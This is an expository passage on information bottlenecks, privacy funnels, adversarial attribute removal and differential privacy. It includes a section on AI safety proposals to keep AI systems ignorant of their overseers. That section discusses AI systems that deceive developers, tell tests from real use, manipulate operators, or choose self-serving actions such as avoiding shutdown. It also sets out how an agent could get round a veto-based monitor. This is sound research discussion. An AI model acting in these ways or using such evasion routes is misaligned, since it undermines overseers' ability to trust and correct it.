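If a representation carries at most 10 bits of information about an application, it carries at most 10 bits about the applicant's sex, religion, health or any other attribute, including those the designer never thought to list. Alemi and colleagues note that their method finds the irrelevant parts of the input automatically, whereas an earlier method for fair models required the user to specify the sensitive parts.

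Many secrets contain so little information that a cap on the representation's information may not hide them. The answer to a yes-or-no question takes at most one bit, so even a one-bit cap can let one such answer through completely. To hide a balanced yes-or-no attribute well through the cap alone, the designer would have to set the cap far below one bit, which would leave almost no information for the task.

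Compression may even retain a sensitive attribute at the expense of other information. If Y is the decision of past recruiters who preferred men, the applicant's sex helps to predict Y, so the bottleneck will keep it and drop other details first. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, likewise conclude that when inputs correlate with a sensitive attribute, controlling only compression and relevance does not prevent disclosure of that attribute.

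### Penalising information about a named attribute

The remedy is to name S and penalise I(Z;S) directly. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider a person who gives an analyst a distorted version of their data in return for some service. The analyst may also try to work out something private from it. The privacy funnel chooses the distortion that solves

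minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R.

The information bottleneck keeps little information about the input while preserving much of the information about one chosen variable. The privacy funnel suits a data release whose later uses nobody knows in advance, because it preserves much of the information about the input and limits only what the release reveals about one chosen variable.

Makhdoumi and colleagues solve the funnel approximately for data with a limited number of possible values. Their procedure starts by releasing the data unchanged, then repeatedly merges two values, such as two neighbouring age groups. At each step it picks the merger that reduces leakage most while keeping I(X;Z) above R, and it stops when no merger is possible. They tried it on a sample from the 1994 US census, where age and income were private and the data for release were age, gender and education. They also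 ran a version that chose mergers to keep leakage as high as possible. The gap between the two results indicates how much more a careless distortion can leak while disclosing the same amount overall, though neither search is sure to find the true minimum or maximum.

When the designer knows the task, the usual objective is to minimise

task error + λ · I(Z;S),

where a larger λ puts more weight on secrecy. The strictest version requires I(Z;S) to be exactly zero. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) uses the term perfect privacy for a representation that meets this condition while still carrying some information about the input. Zhong and colleagues combine it with the bottleneck, maximising I(Z;Y) under a cap on I(X;Z) with no leakage at all. A useful solution exists only if one could change the mix of inputs in some way that alters the proportions of Y and leaves the proportions of S as they were.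 If the task variable is the same as the secret, for example, no such change exists.

For the two-field form, the hospital could achieve perfect privacy by sorting applicants into three groups:

| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A | a random quarter of the licensed | all the licensed |
| B | the remaining licensed | a random three-quarters of the unlicensed |
| C | all the unlicensed | the remaining unlicensed |

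For both sexes, 20% of applicants land in A, 60% in B and 20% in C, so the group alone reveals nothing about sex. It still provides 0.4 bits about the licence, since everyone in A has one and nobody in C does. But the encoder has to use the applicant's sex to produce this result, placing licensed men in A every time and licensed women only a quarter of the time. The group can also reveal sex to an observer who already knows whether the applicant has a licence, because any licensed applicant in B must be a woman.

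### Three ways to train the penalty

The designer of a neural network usually cannot calculate I(Z;S), for the same reason they cannot calculate I(X;Z), so the training methods use a computable substitute.

**Adversarial removal** trains a probe to read S from the representation while training the encoder to defeat it. For each batch of examples, the procedure is as follows:

1. The encoder turns each input into a representation Z.
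2. One predictor estimates the task variable Y from Z, and the probe estimates S from Z.
3. Each of them receives an ordinary gradient update that reduces its own error.
4. The task predictor's gradient continues back into the encoder unchanged. The probe's gradient first passes through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ.
5. The encoder takes a step along the combined gradient, which lowers the task error and raises the probe's error.

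The reversal layer passes Z unchanged in the other direction, from the encoder to the probe. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) defined the layer for another purpose, to stop a network's features from showing which of two collections an example came from. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) explains the layer's practical advantage, which is that standard gradient training performs all the updates even though the encoder and the probe are trained for opposite objectives.

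The connection with mutual information runs through the probe's cross-entropy, the average number of nats by which it is surprised at the true value of S. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) derives the adversarial objective from the bound

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − (cross-entropy of the probe).

For a balanced yes-or-no attribute S, the entropy H(S) is 0.69 nats. If the probe's cross-entropy is 0.65 nats, the representation carries at least 0.04 nats about S. It may carry much more that a better probe would detect. Adversarial removal therefore reduces a lower bound on the information, and a new probe often detects information that the first one missed.

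**Variational upper bounds** approach the true value from the safe side. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) makes this its main argument against adversarial removal. All the information that Z has about S comes through the input X, so the chain rule gives I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S). The fixed distribution r(z) already supplies an upper bound on I(Z;X). For the other term, the designer trains a decoder q(x|z,s) that reconstructs the input from the representation and the true value of S together. This gives

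I(Z;S) ≤ average of D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) + reconstruction error − H(X|S),

where the reconstruction error is the average of −log q(x|z,s). Each training step computes the divergence and the reconstruction error, adds them to the task error with a weight λ, and updates the encoder and both decoders to reduce the total. Because the reconstructing decoder receives S for free, the encoder gains nothing by storing S in Z, while the divergence makes storing it costly. *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) also supplies S separately to its decoder. A user can then keep Z fixed, change S and see what the model would produce for an otherwise similar person of the other sex.

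The last term, H(X|S), does not depend on the encoder, so training can ignore it. However, its value is unknown for images or text, so the designer can tell that the bound is falling but not whether it has reached, for example, 0.02 nats.

**Noise added to the representation** can give an actual number. The designer limits the size of each number that the encoder outputs, much as DP-SGD clips gradients, and then adds random noise before anything else uses it. If the average square of the encoder's output is at most P and the Gaussian noise has variance σ², a standard result in information theory states that one number carries at most

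½ ln(1 + P/σ²) nats

about the input, and therefore about S. With P = 1 and σ = 5 this is about 0.02 nats, whatever the encoder does. But a representation usually contains hundreds of numbers. A hundred of them at this noise level could carry up to 2 nats, nearly three times what is needed to reveal a person's sex. The noise also obscures the useful information along with the secret.

Training can make the noise more selective. *MaSS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) feeds random noise as an extra input to the network that transforms the data, so training determines which features the noise disturbs. The user sets a maximum for the information leaked about each sensitive attribute, and the penalty applies only while the estimated leakage exceeds that maximum. A probe trained alongside the network estimates the leakage, so the method shares the weakness of adversarial removal.

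### An experiment on tweets

In *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity* (2022), Colombo, Staerman and colleagues compared several penalties on a collection of tweets. In one task, a classifier predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the sensitive attribute was whether the tweet's author was Black or white. Both variables were balanced, so guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers took BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, continued training it with each penalty, and then trained a new probe from scratch on the finished representations.

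| Penalty | Accuracy on the task | New probe's accuracy on race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial removal | 82.2% | 75.3% |
| Estimated mutual information | 74.9% | 55.0% |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 78.4% | 52.3% |

The Sinkhorn divergence measures how far, in total, the representations of one group would have to move to match those of the other. It needs no probe during training. With this penalty, the classifier did 3.3 percentage points worse on the task, and the new probe did little better than guessing. Adversarial removal did not reduce task performance here, but it also hid very little. It worked better on a smaller network with no earlier training, where it reduced the probe's accuracy from 66.1% to 55.4% and lowered task performance by half a point.

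The result shows that a language model can lose most of what one kind of probe can detect about an attribute with a moderate drop in performance. If a probe predicts race correctly 79.1% of the time, the representation carries at least 0.26 bits about race. At 52.3% accuracy the minimum is about 0.002 bits, but the representation could carry more that a different probe would find. The race labels were also approximate, because the dataset's creators inferred them automatically from each author's location and word choice.

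### From information to behaviour

The strongest argument for minimising I(Z;S) is that a small value limits how differently a system can behave, whatever the system does with the representation. Suppose that all its decisions pass through Z and that S is a balanced binary variable, such as sex in the hospital's pool. Let P₀ be the distribution of Z for women, P₁ the distribution for men, and M the average of the two. The mutual information is then the average divergence of the two distributions from M:

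I(Z;S) = ½D(P₀‖M) + ½D(P₁‖M).

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality relates it to the divergence. If the divergence is in nats,

D(P‖Q) ≥ 2 · TV(P,Q)².

Let d be the distance between P₀ and P₁. Since M lies halfway between them, each is at a distance of d/2 from M. Each divergence is therefore at least 2(d/2)² = d²/2, and so is their average. It follows that I(Z;S) ≥ d²/2, or

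d ≤ √(2 · I(Z;S)).

The rate of any decision that the system makes from Z, with or without added randomness, can differ between the two groups by at most d. If Z carries 0.02 nats about sex, the limit is √0.04 = 0.2. A model that invites 50% of the women to an interview must then invite between 30% and 70% of the men. To lower the limit to one percentage point, the designer would need to reduce the information to 0.00005 nats.

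The bound is close to the actual value in the earlier licence example. The output carried 0.28 bits (0.19 nats) of information about sex, which limits the difference in licence rates to 0.62. The actual difference was 0.6.

The same limit applies to an attacker, since a guess about S is also a decision made from Z. Zhao and colleagues define an attacker's advantage as the difference in how often the attacker guesses "man" for men and for women. At 0.02 nats of mutual information, this difference is at most 0.2, so with a balanced attribute the attacker is right at most 60% of the time. Makhdoumi and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to prove, more generally, that if an attacker's losses never exceed L in size, seeing Z reduces the expected loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(S;Z). A designer therefore does not have to predict how an attacker will use the information. Differential privacy similarly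 protects against unforeseen uses.

The square root makes the guarantee demanding, and it becomes weaker if S is unbalanced. When a fraction p of cases have one value of S, the same derivation gives

d ≤ √(I(Z;S) / (2p(1 − p))).

If only 1% of a model's requests are safety tests, its behaviour on tests and on other requests could differ by any amount, even if the representation carries only 0.02 nats about whether a request is a test. Mutual information is an average, so it can be tiny even though the model often recognises the rare case. Repetition causes a similar problem. If a system remembers 25 requests from the same situation, and each representation contributes 0.02 nats, the total may reach 0.5 nats. The limit on the difference in behaviour is then 1, the maximum possible, even for a balanced attribute.

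The bound also concerns groups rather than individuals. In the three-group scheme above, I(Z;S) is zero, so any decision made from the group alone will favour men and women equally often. Yet a licensed woman is much less likely than a licensed man to land in group A. The scheme would satisfy someone who objects to unequal overall rates, but not someone who objects to unequal treatment of equally qualified applicants.

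### What the method offers that differential privacy does not

A penalty on I(Z;S) protects people who apply after the model is trained. Differential privacy does not cover them, because they have no record in the training data. The hospital's model may learn from thousands of files how men and women differ and still represent the person it is assessing with almost no information about that person's sex.

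Supporters also claim that specifying which information to hide leaves more of the data usable. Chen and colleagues tested their method on motion-sensor recordings, aiming to hide each person's sex and identity but keep their activity recognisable. After the transformation, a classifier retained 90% of its advantage over guessing for activity, although the method had been trained without activity labels. It retained none of that advantage for sex and 0.3% for identity.

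Another of their experiments transformed voice recordings to hide the speaker's sex, accent and age. Probes could then predict none of the three better than guessing, but 85% of the advantage over guessing remained for recognising the individual speaker. Anyone who knows the speakers could still look up the sex of a person they had recognised. The probes for sex, accent and age were trained alongside the transformation, so their failure probably reflects weak probes more than an absence of information.

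Zhao and colleagues directly compared adversarial methods with differential privacy on census records and photographs of faces. They tested DP-SGD and local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's data before it is shared. The differentially private methods either added enough noise to hide the attribute but damaged task performance, or added so little that the attribute and the task information both stayed readable. Adversarial methods gave a better balance. This is unsurprising, since differential privacy was not designed to hide one attribute selectively, but it supports using a different tool for that purpose.

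The penalty covers only the attributes that the designer names, and training needs examples labelled with those attributes. A hospital that wants its model to ignore applicants' sex therefore has to collect that information and give it to the training procedure. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* notes that its own method does not need the labels after training.

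## The case for keeping an AI system ignorant of its overseers, and the objections

Some AI safety researchers want to limit what an AI system knows about the people who assess it. They worry that a capable system could pursue goals its developers did not intend and behave well only while the developers were watching. The system would need to know something about the developers to do this, so the researchers propose to withhold that knowledge.

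*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) lists what a system would have to know to deceive its developers. It would need to know that it is an AI model, that its goals differ from theirs, and that they would probably switch it off if they found out. It would also need to know what behaviour they approve of and how to tell a test from real use. If they inspect its internal computations, it would need a rough idea of how they do so. The essay argues that a system missing much of this would get only one attempt to fool competent overseers and would be unlikely to succeed.

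### Why ignorance might help

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant make a broader case against building systems that contain human models, meaning anything that predicts or imitates people's preferences, judgement or behaviour. They imagine an AI system that designs a city's transit network. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system knows about transport but nothing about people's judgement, the designs probably are good. If it can also predict what reviewers approve of, the designs may look good because the system fitted them to the reviewers. In their terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the reviewers' judgement, so their review is a less independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the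 subject.

Keeping the system ignorant of its overseers does not entirely remove the pressure towards designs that fool them. Developers also select for such designs when they reject flawed ones and adjust the system until its designs pass. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than throughout the system's own search for a design.

The other main argument for keeping a system ignorant of its overseers is that if a programming error reverses the sign of its objective, it is better for that objective to be about puzzles than about what people want. A small change could also turn a system that predicts people accurately into one that manipulates them.

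A related argument is that a system meant to have no model of humans would be easier to monitor. Suppose the developers have tools that show roughly what a system is reasoning about. They may be able to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but it is probably much harder to tell whether the system is reasoning about people to help them or to manipulate them. If the system is supposed to have no model of humans, any sign of one is a warning, and the developers don't have to make the harder distinction.

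The main counterargument is that a system learns about humans from their oversight. Developers can reward a system only for its results, such as correctly predicting a protein's shape, or also for how it reached them, which lets them discourage reasoning that looks dishonest or reckless. But feedback on the reasoning contains information about what reviewers notice and like, and training pushes the system to learn it. Developers who want a system ignorant of its overseers may therefore have to give up one of their better ways of keeping it honest, and accept correct answers from reasoning that nobody has checked.

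Feedback on reasoning could greatly increase what a physics system learns about people, but a marketing system would have to learn about them anyway. Critics of the proposal conclude that the choice of task largely determines how much a system models people, and that developers could reduce the danger by favouring physics and engineering over sales. They also doubt that ignorance would protect anyone from a far more capable system. If such a system had goals that required resources, it would have a reason to study the people who control those resources, and it might learn quickly.

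Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. They admit it is unclear how to get useful work from a system without human models, since a transit network is for people and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. They conclude only that researchers neglect the approach and should put more effort into it.

### Vetoing computations that reveal the operator

Withholding data about people may not keep a system ignorant of them, because it can deduce things it was not told. But the evidence it receives limits what it can deduce. In *AI in a vat*, a study of simulated environments for testing AI agents, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) point out that an agent learns about the world only through the outcomes of its actions. If two worlds produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities for every sequence of actions, no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent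 it is. A system in a sealed simulation with no trace of people could therefore stay ignorant of them. If it reads human text or answers human questions, however, it receives a great deal of evidence about people, and its ignorance depends on how much it can work out.

One design tries to limit deduction directly. Imagine an operator who reads an AI agent's plans for curing cancer and approves or rejects them. The agent may think about cancer, but not about how to get a bad plan past the operator. A second program, the predictor, controls which computations the agent may run and is at least as good as the agent at guessing their results. K is the store of results so far, and R is the operator's response to a plan. When the agent requests a computation X:

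1. The predictor estimates R from K.
2. It estimates R again from K together with x, the result of X.
3. It refuses the request if the second estimate is much more certain than the first, that is, if H(R|K) − H(R|K, X = x) exceeds a set limit.
4. Otherwise it adds x to K, where the agent can use it.

The entropy here measures uncertainty about the results of computations. The millionth digit of π has only one possible value, so its entropy in the ordinary sense is zero, but someone who has not calculated it can still be unsure what it is. The design assumes that a detailed enough computation could reproduce the operator's responses, and that the predictor can likewise assign probability to more than one possible response.

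The veto is meant to make the agent safe by keeping the predictor's uncertainty about R high. The predictor is at least as good at prediction as the agent, so if the agent could use K to predict the operator well enough to manipulate them, the predictor could predict them that well too, and its uncertainty about R would be low.

One of the design's weaknesses is that the vetoes themselves reveal information. The agent can infer from a refusal that X has a bearing on the operator, and from an approval that X has little or none. Each answer can carry up to one bit, so 20 well-chosen requests could in principle single out one of about a million possible descriptions of the operator.

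A limit on information about the operator's whole response can also miss what the agent learns about part of it. Suppose the operator is equally likely to approve or reject a plan and, when rejecting it, gives one of four equally likely reasons. The uncertainty about the response is 1 bit for the verdict plus half of 2 bits for the reason, since a reason is given only half the time, or 2 bits in total. Now suppose a computation shows that the operator will certainly reject the plan. The verdict is no longer uncertain, but a reason will now certainly be given, so its full 2 bits count and the total is unchanged. The predictor would therefore detect no change and allow the computation, although it reveals the verdict to the agent. The designer could limit information about the verdict separately, but would have to think of doing so beforehand.

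A predictor that can already infer the operator's responses is also a problem, because no computation would improve its predictions and it would approve every request. As K grows, the predictor needs more time to read it, and with that time it may find that results it previously approved reveal information about the operator. The agent might also request a computation that is a capable program, which could search for outputs that the predictor wrongly classifies as harmless.

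Even with a perfect predictor, the task would conflict with the restriction. A plan that cures cancer is useful only if the operator would want it, so finding it means learning something about what the operator will approve. A strict limit forbids useful computations along with manipulative ones. If the limit is loose enough to allow the useful ones, the agent may learn enough about the operator to find a bad plan that they would approve.

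The design also assumes that a system has to model people well to do them serious harm. That may be false, since a system could release a weapon without understanding anyone's psychology. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, therefore try to remove the system's incentive to do harm rather than its knowledge of people. Their theoretical agent works in a sealed room with an operator and seeks reward only for the current session. The session ends when the operator leaves the room, so the agent has no reason to try to influence the world outside. Under an assumption that they test only in part, they prove that the agent eventually comes to believe that nothing it causes outside can raise its reward. The agent needs too much computation to build, but the argument does not require it to be ignorant of anyone.

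### Erasing what exceeds a safe baseline

Another design uses adversarial removal with reversed gradients to erase a whole forbidden subject from the system's representation. Complete erasure would probably ruin the system, so the designer first chooses a simpler model that everyone already considers safe. Training then erases only the information about the subject that the new system has and the simpler model lacks.

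Suppose the task is to play text adventure games and the forbidden subject is human psychology. The baseline is an ordinary language model that predicts people's replies in conversation with an average error of 3 nats per word. If a probe can predict those replies from the new system's representation with an error of 2.8 nats, the system's knowledge exceeds the baseline by 0.2 nats and the reversed gradient reduces it. If the probe's error is 3.1 nats, the scheme applies no reversed gradient. The same scheme might let a system do engineering inside a closed box while knowing no more about the outside world than a simple model does.

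The baseline makes the aim more realistic, but the designer still has to specify the forbidden subject in enough detail to train a probe on it. Any list of questions about psychology will be incomplete, and training will favour any useful knowledge the list does not cover. It would be safer to erase everything except a permitted subject, but the designer would then need a dataset that defines that subject, and it is hard to know in advance whether the dataset defines it too narrowly or too widely.

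Training may also reward the knowledge that the penalty discourages. A system that ranks posts on a social network does better the more accurately it predicts what people will click on, which involves knowing their psychology. In the closed box, facts about the immediate surroundings may be very useful to the system and facts about distant people less so. The penalty reduces the benefit of acquiring such knowledge, but a capable system may still gain enough from it to acquire it.

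### Training for ignorance

A third design, antitraining, turns ignorance into something to maximise. The learning algorithm receives examples from a subject it should learn and from another that it should not. It must produce a model f whose error on the permitted subject comes within a fixed tolerance of the lowest possible. Among the models that qualify, it should choose the one that helps least with the forbidden subject:

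ignorance = average of loss(w, B(f, T, z)).

Here z is a new question from the forbidden subject and w is its correct answer. B is the best possible predictor of w for someone who has the model f and a set T of m solved examples from that subject. This person knows that f is accurate on the permitted subject, but not how the algorithm produced f.

The solved examples help reveal knowledge stored in a model in a form that an outsider cannot interpret. Without any examples (m = 0), a model with such knowledge of the forbidden subject would pass as ignorant. A few examples let the outsider work out how the model represents the subject, which is much faster than learning the subject from nothing. If 20 examples are enough with the model and 2,000 are necessary without it, the model contained the knowledge. This test is stricter than an ordinary probe because B makes the best possible use of the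 model.

The test is also impossible to run in realistic cases, because B averages over every pair of subjects that might exist, weighted by an assumed probability for each, and no computer can calculate that average for a sufficiently general set of possibilities. Antitraining is therefore more a definition of the designer's goal than a method for achieving it.

The accuracy requirement limits how much information can be kept out of the model. An accurate transit planner has to encode where people travel and how long they will wait for a bus, and anyone who has the planner can extract those facts. The definition also doesn't cover a model that keeps learning. A system that reads its users' messages collects its own examples from the forbidden subject, so excluding that subject at the start may only delay the system's learning about it.

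### A fixed fact has no distribution

The mutual-information version of the proposal has a more basic difficulty. Mutual information is useful only if the sensitive attribute S can take different values, as an applicant's sex does from one application to the next. "What humans are like" is a fixed fact about the world, so it does not vary between inputs or between training runs.

If S has only one possible value, H(S) is zero, so I(S;Z) is also zero, even if the representation Z contains a complete theory of human psychology. To make the measure meaningful, one would have to repeat the whole training process in many worlds with different kinds of humans and see whether the representations differed. The data-processing inequality does not help either, because it covers only random variables, and a system can learn a great deal about a fixed fact by thinking.

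Instead of using the formula, a designer could train a probe to answer questions about humans from the representation. But the probe can learn the answers from its own training examples, and it will then succeed even if the representation doesn't contain them. Giving the probe few examples or little computing power might prevent this, but a weak probe can miss information that the representation does contain.

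The other two designs avoid the problem by replacing real variation with assumed probabilities. The veto design uses the predictor's uncertainty about the operator, and antitraining uses assumed probabilities for different possible worlds. Each gives a meaningful number, but its reliability depends on the assumptions behind it.

The objection applies to fixed facts, such as how developers usually test models, but not to facts that vary. Whether a particular request is a test varies between requests, so the mutual information between that fact and the representation is well defined. Developers can also make some facts vary. If they choose audit dates at random, they know the probability of each date and can measure how much a system has found out. Security engineers similarly distrust a system that is safe only while nobody knows how it works. They prefer one that relies on a secret key, which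 they can choose at random and replace.

### Differential privacy and facts in many documents

Differential privacy seems to supply the missing comparison. It compares training with and without particular records, so it doesn't need probabilities for different kinds of humans. One could ask a well-defined question about how much the model would differ if it were trained without any of the documents that describe how people oversee AI systems.

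Text about AI is spread across too many documents for per-document differential privacy to limit its combined influence. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, searched a large training corpus for text about AI, including fiction about evil machines, and flagged 9.3% of the data. In a corpus of 100 million documents, that would be 9.3 million. If each document has an ε of 0.1, group privacy gives an ε of 930,000 for all of them together, which is no practical limit.

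A much smaller ε would not solve the problem. An ε of 1 for the whole 9.3% implies an ε of about 10.8 for the entire corpus. Training on the corpus could then make any result at most about 47,000 times more likely than training on nothing would. An untrained network's chance of writing fluent English is so small that it would still be practically zero after being multiplied by 47,000. The ratio between the two values of ε depends only on the share of documents, so more data would not help. Differential privacy can limit the influence of a fact that appears in one or two documents, such as a leaked plan for next month's tests, but not of a fact that a tenth of the corpus discusses.

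To treat all the relevant documents as a single record, like the hospital's emails about one patient, the developer would first have to find them, and could then simply leave them out. A document that the developer never uses cannot affect the weights, which is a stronger guarantee than any noise provides. But this guarantee covers only the documents the developer found, and the remaining ones may contain the same facts.

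### Leaving the documents out

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* proposes keeping an AI system ignorant of its overseers by limiting its training data. Developers would leave out machine learning research papers and the main online forums for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The essay's guess is that this would remove about 80% of the dangerous material.

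The essay answers three objections. The first is that some developers want AI systems to help with alignment research, which requires knowing the field. The essay suggests that developers first train a model without this material, check that it is safe, and only then train it further on alignment research. Even that model should never see the exact protocols for testing it. The second objection is that machine-learning papers may improve a model's general reasoning. The essay argues that the loss would probably be small, at least for the forums, which make up a tiny part of the training data, and that it is worth accepting anyway. The third is that a very intelligent system could infer whatever is missing. The essay grants that this may be true, but argues that the filter takes little effort and probably does some good.

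The 80% figure depends on a few websites holding most of the material. The search by Tice and colleagues flagged nearly a tenth of a general web corpus, which suggests the material is more widely spread. Much of that text is probably harmless, but facts such as "companies test AI models before they release them" also appear in news reports, novels and product manuals.

The best evidence that filtering can produce lasting ignorance comes from work on a different subject, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, and the filter flagged every document that contained at least two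 of those terms. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, 8.42% of the main training data. A milder version used a trained classifier in the final stage of training to readmit flagged documents that it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the forbidden biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that models could answer without reading them. They also scored each answer separately so models could not compare the options. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

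O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, these models still resisted better than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Earlier suppression methods usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary further training on encyclopedia articles also undid the suppression, but left the filtered models as ignorant as before. The attack was not very large, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run more. They think suitable text would be harder to get, since the test questions and papers they used had cost over $200,000 to produce.

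The filter failed when the researchers put the missing facts in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Suppression training helped here, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied abstract together.

### From biology to the system's own situation

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, similarly concludes that filtering may prevent complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons, better than simple behaviour, such as offensive text. It adds that developers can hardly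 be sure of removing every instance of harmful material from large datasets.

A system's knowledge of its own situation includes both specific and general facts. The wording of a particular safety test is specific and may appear in only a few documents, so it resembles the biology knowledge in the filtering experiments. The fact that AI systems have developers who watch them is general and easy to infer. A developer who tells a model that it is an AI assistant also supplies part of this knowledge in the prompt, and filtering failed in the biology experiments when the prompt contained the missing information. Those experiments also used fairly small models, so they don't show whether a much more capable model could deduce the missing facts from the remaining text.

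The study by Tice and colleagues is more relevant because they removed text about AI itself from the training data. They used models of the same size and a similar amount of training data, then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between an action its developers would want and one that served the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. In scenarios based on articles about AI safety, the model trained on ordinary data chose the action that served the AI 45% of the time, and the filtered model chose it 31% of the time. In scenarios based on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

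Adding text worked better than removing it. When the researchers kept the original data and added invented documents in which AI systems behaved well, about 1% of the total, the rates fell to 9% on the article questions and 6% on the textbook questions. The 6% is more impressive because the documents covered only situations like those in the article questions. The documents often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so this model was trained on more text about such situations than the filtered one and still behaved better.

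The experiment measured the model's choices. Because each scenario told the model what situation it was in, and the filter deliberately kept basic facts about AI, the results do not indicate whether the filtered model was worse at recognising its own situation. They weaken the case for removing everything about AI, since that would also remove the examples of good behaviour. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because these could help the model infer when someone is reading it. Filtering might keep the model from learning these details if few documents contain them and nobody later pastes one into the prompt or gives the model a search engine that can find one.

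## Does one guarantee imply the other?

Training a model with differential privacy also limits the mutual information between the model and any one training record, given all the other records. The reverse usually doesn't hold. Because mutual information is an average, a procedure can have very low mutual information with each record and still expose someone completely. Neither limit on training data protects a person whose job application the finished model processes, unless the designer also adds noise to the model's representation of the application.

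### From epsilon to nats

Let Xᵢ be one record, X₋ᵢ all the other records, and Y the output of a procedure with pure differential privacy, such as a noisy count or a set of trained weights. If ε refers to replacing one record with another, then

I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε · tanh(ε/2) nats,

where tanh(ε/2) = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), a number between 0 and 1.

Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, prove the two results behind this inequality. The first limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, between the output's distributions on two neighbouring datasets. Differential privacy keeps every log ratio between −ε and ε. They cannot all equal ε, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so a dataset that makes some outputs more likely must make others less likely. The largest possible average is ε · tanh(ε/2),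 reached when the output has two values, with log ratios of ε and −ε.

The second result extends the first limit from pairs of neighbouring datasets to mutual information. To an observer who knows every record except Xᵢ, the output follows a mixture of the distributions that the possible values of Xᵢ would produce. The conditional mutual information between the output and Xᵢ is the average divergence of the true distribution from this mixture. Divergence from a mixture is never more than the average divergence from its components, and each component comes from a neighbouring dataset, so the first limit also bounds the conditional mutual information.

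For randomised response, where ε = ln 3, tanh(ε/2) is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5 and the limit is 0.55 nats. The actual information is much lower if a respondent is equally likely to have either true answer. The reported answer is then correct with probability 3/4 and carries ln 2 − h(1/4) = 0.69 − 0.56 = 0.13 nats, where h is the entropy of a two-valued variable. The whole gap comes from the second result, because the divergence between the two answer distributions is exactly 0.55 nats but their mixture lies halfway between them. Divergence grows roughly with the square of distance, so half the distance gives about a quarter of the divergence.

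For small ε the limit is close to ε²/2. It is 0.005 nats at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 nats at ε = 1. Above ε = 1.25 it exceeds 0.69 nats, the most that can be learned about a yes-or-no record, so it no longer restricts what is learned about such a record. At ε = 8 it is about 8 nats, enough to answer 11 yes-or-no questions about a person.

### A definition between pure and approximate differential privacy

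Cuff and Yu base a definition of privacy on the left-hand side of the inequality, I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ). A procedure satisfies the definition if this quantity stays below v nats for every record and every possible probability distribution of the dataset. Pure differential privacy implies this definition with v = ε · tanh(ε/2), and the definition implies approximate differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = √(2v). If the records or the outputs can take only a limited number of values, approximate differential privacy also implies the new definition, with a v that grows with the number of values.

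The definition must condition on the other records, because otherwise it would reject some differentially private procedures. Cuff and Yu give the example of a dataset in which every record is a copy of the same coin flip. A noisy average over many such records reveals the flip clearly, so it carries almost 1 bit about each record. But someone who knows the other records already knows the flip, so they learn nothing from the average.

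The definition would be too lenient if it dropped the conditioning and assumed independent records. Suppose a program publishes only whether Ada and Byron gave the same answer to a yes-or-no survey question. A stranger who considers all combinations of answers equally likely learns nothing about Ada's answer, but Byron can work it out from his own.

The maximum over distributions is necessary because mutual information depends on how predictable the data are. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a certain genetic disorder, and a hospital publishes every patient's status. Each published status carries only 0.001 nats on average, because readers could have guessed almost all of them correctly, yet the hospital has exposed every patient with the disorder. The maximum also covers a population in which half the people have the disorder, where the same procedure reveals 0.69 nats about each patient and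 fails the test. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) explains that taking the maximum makes privacy a property of the procedure, with no assumption about the data.

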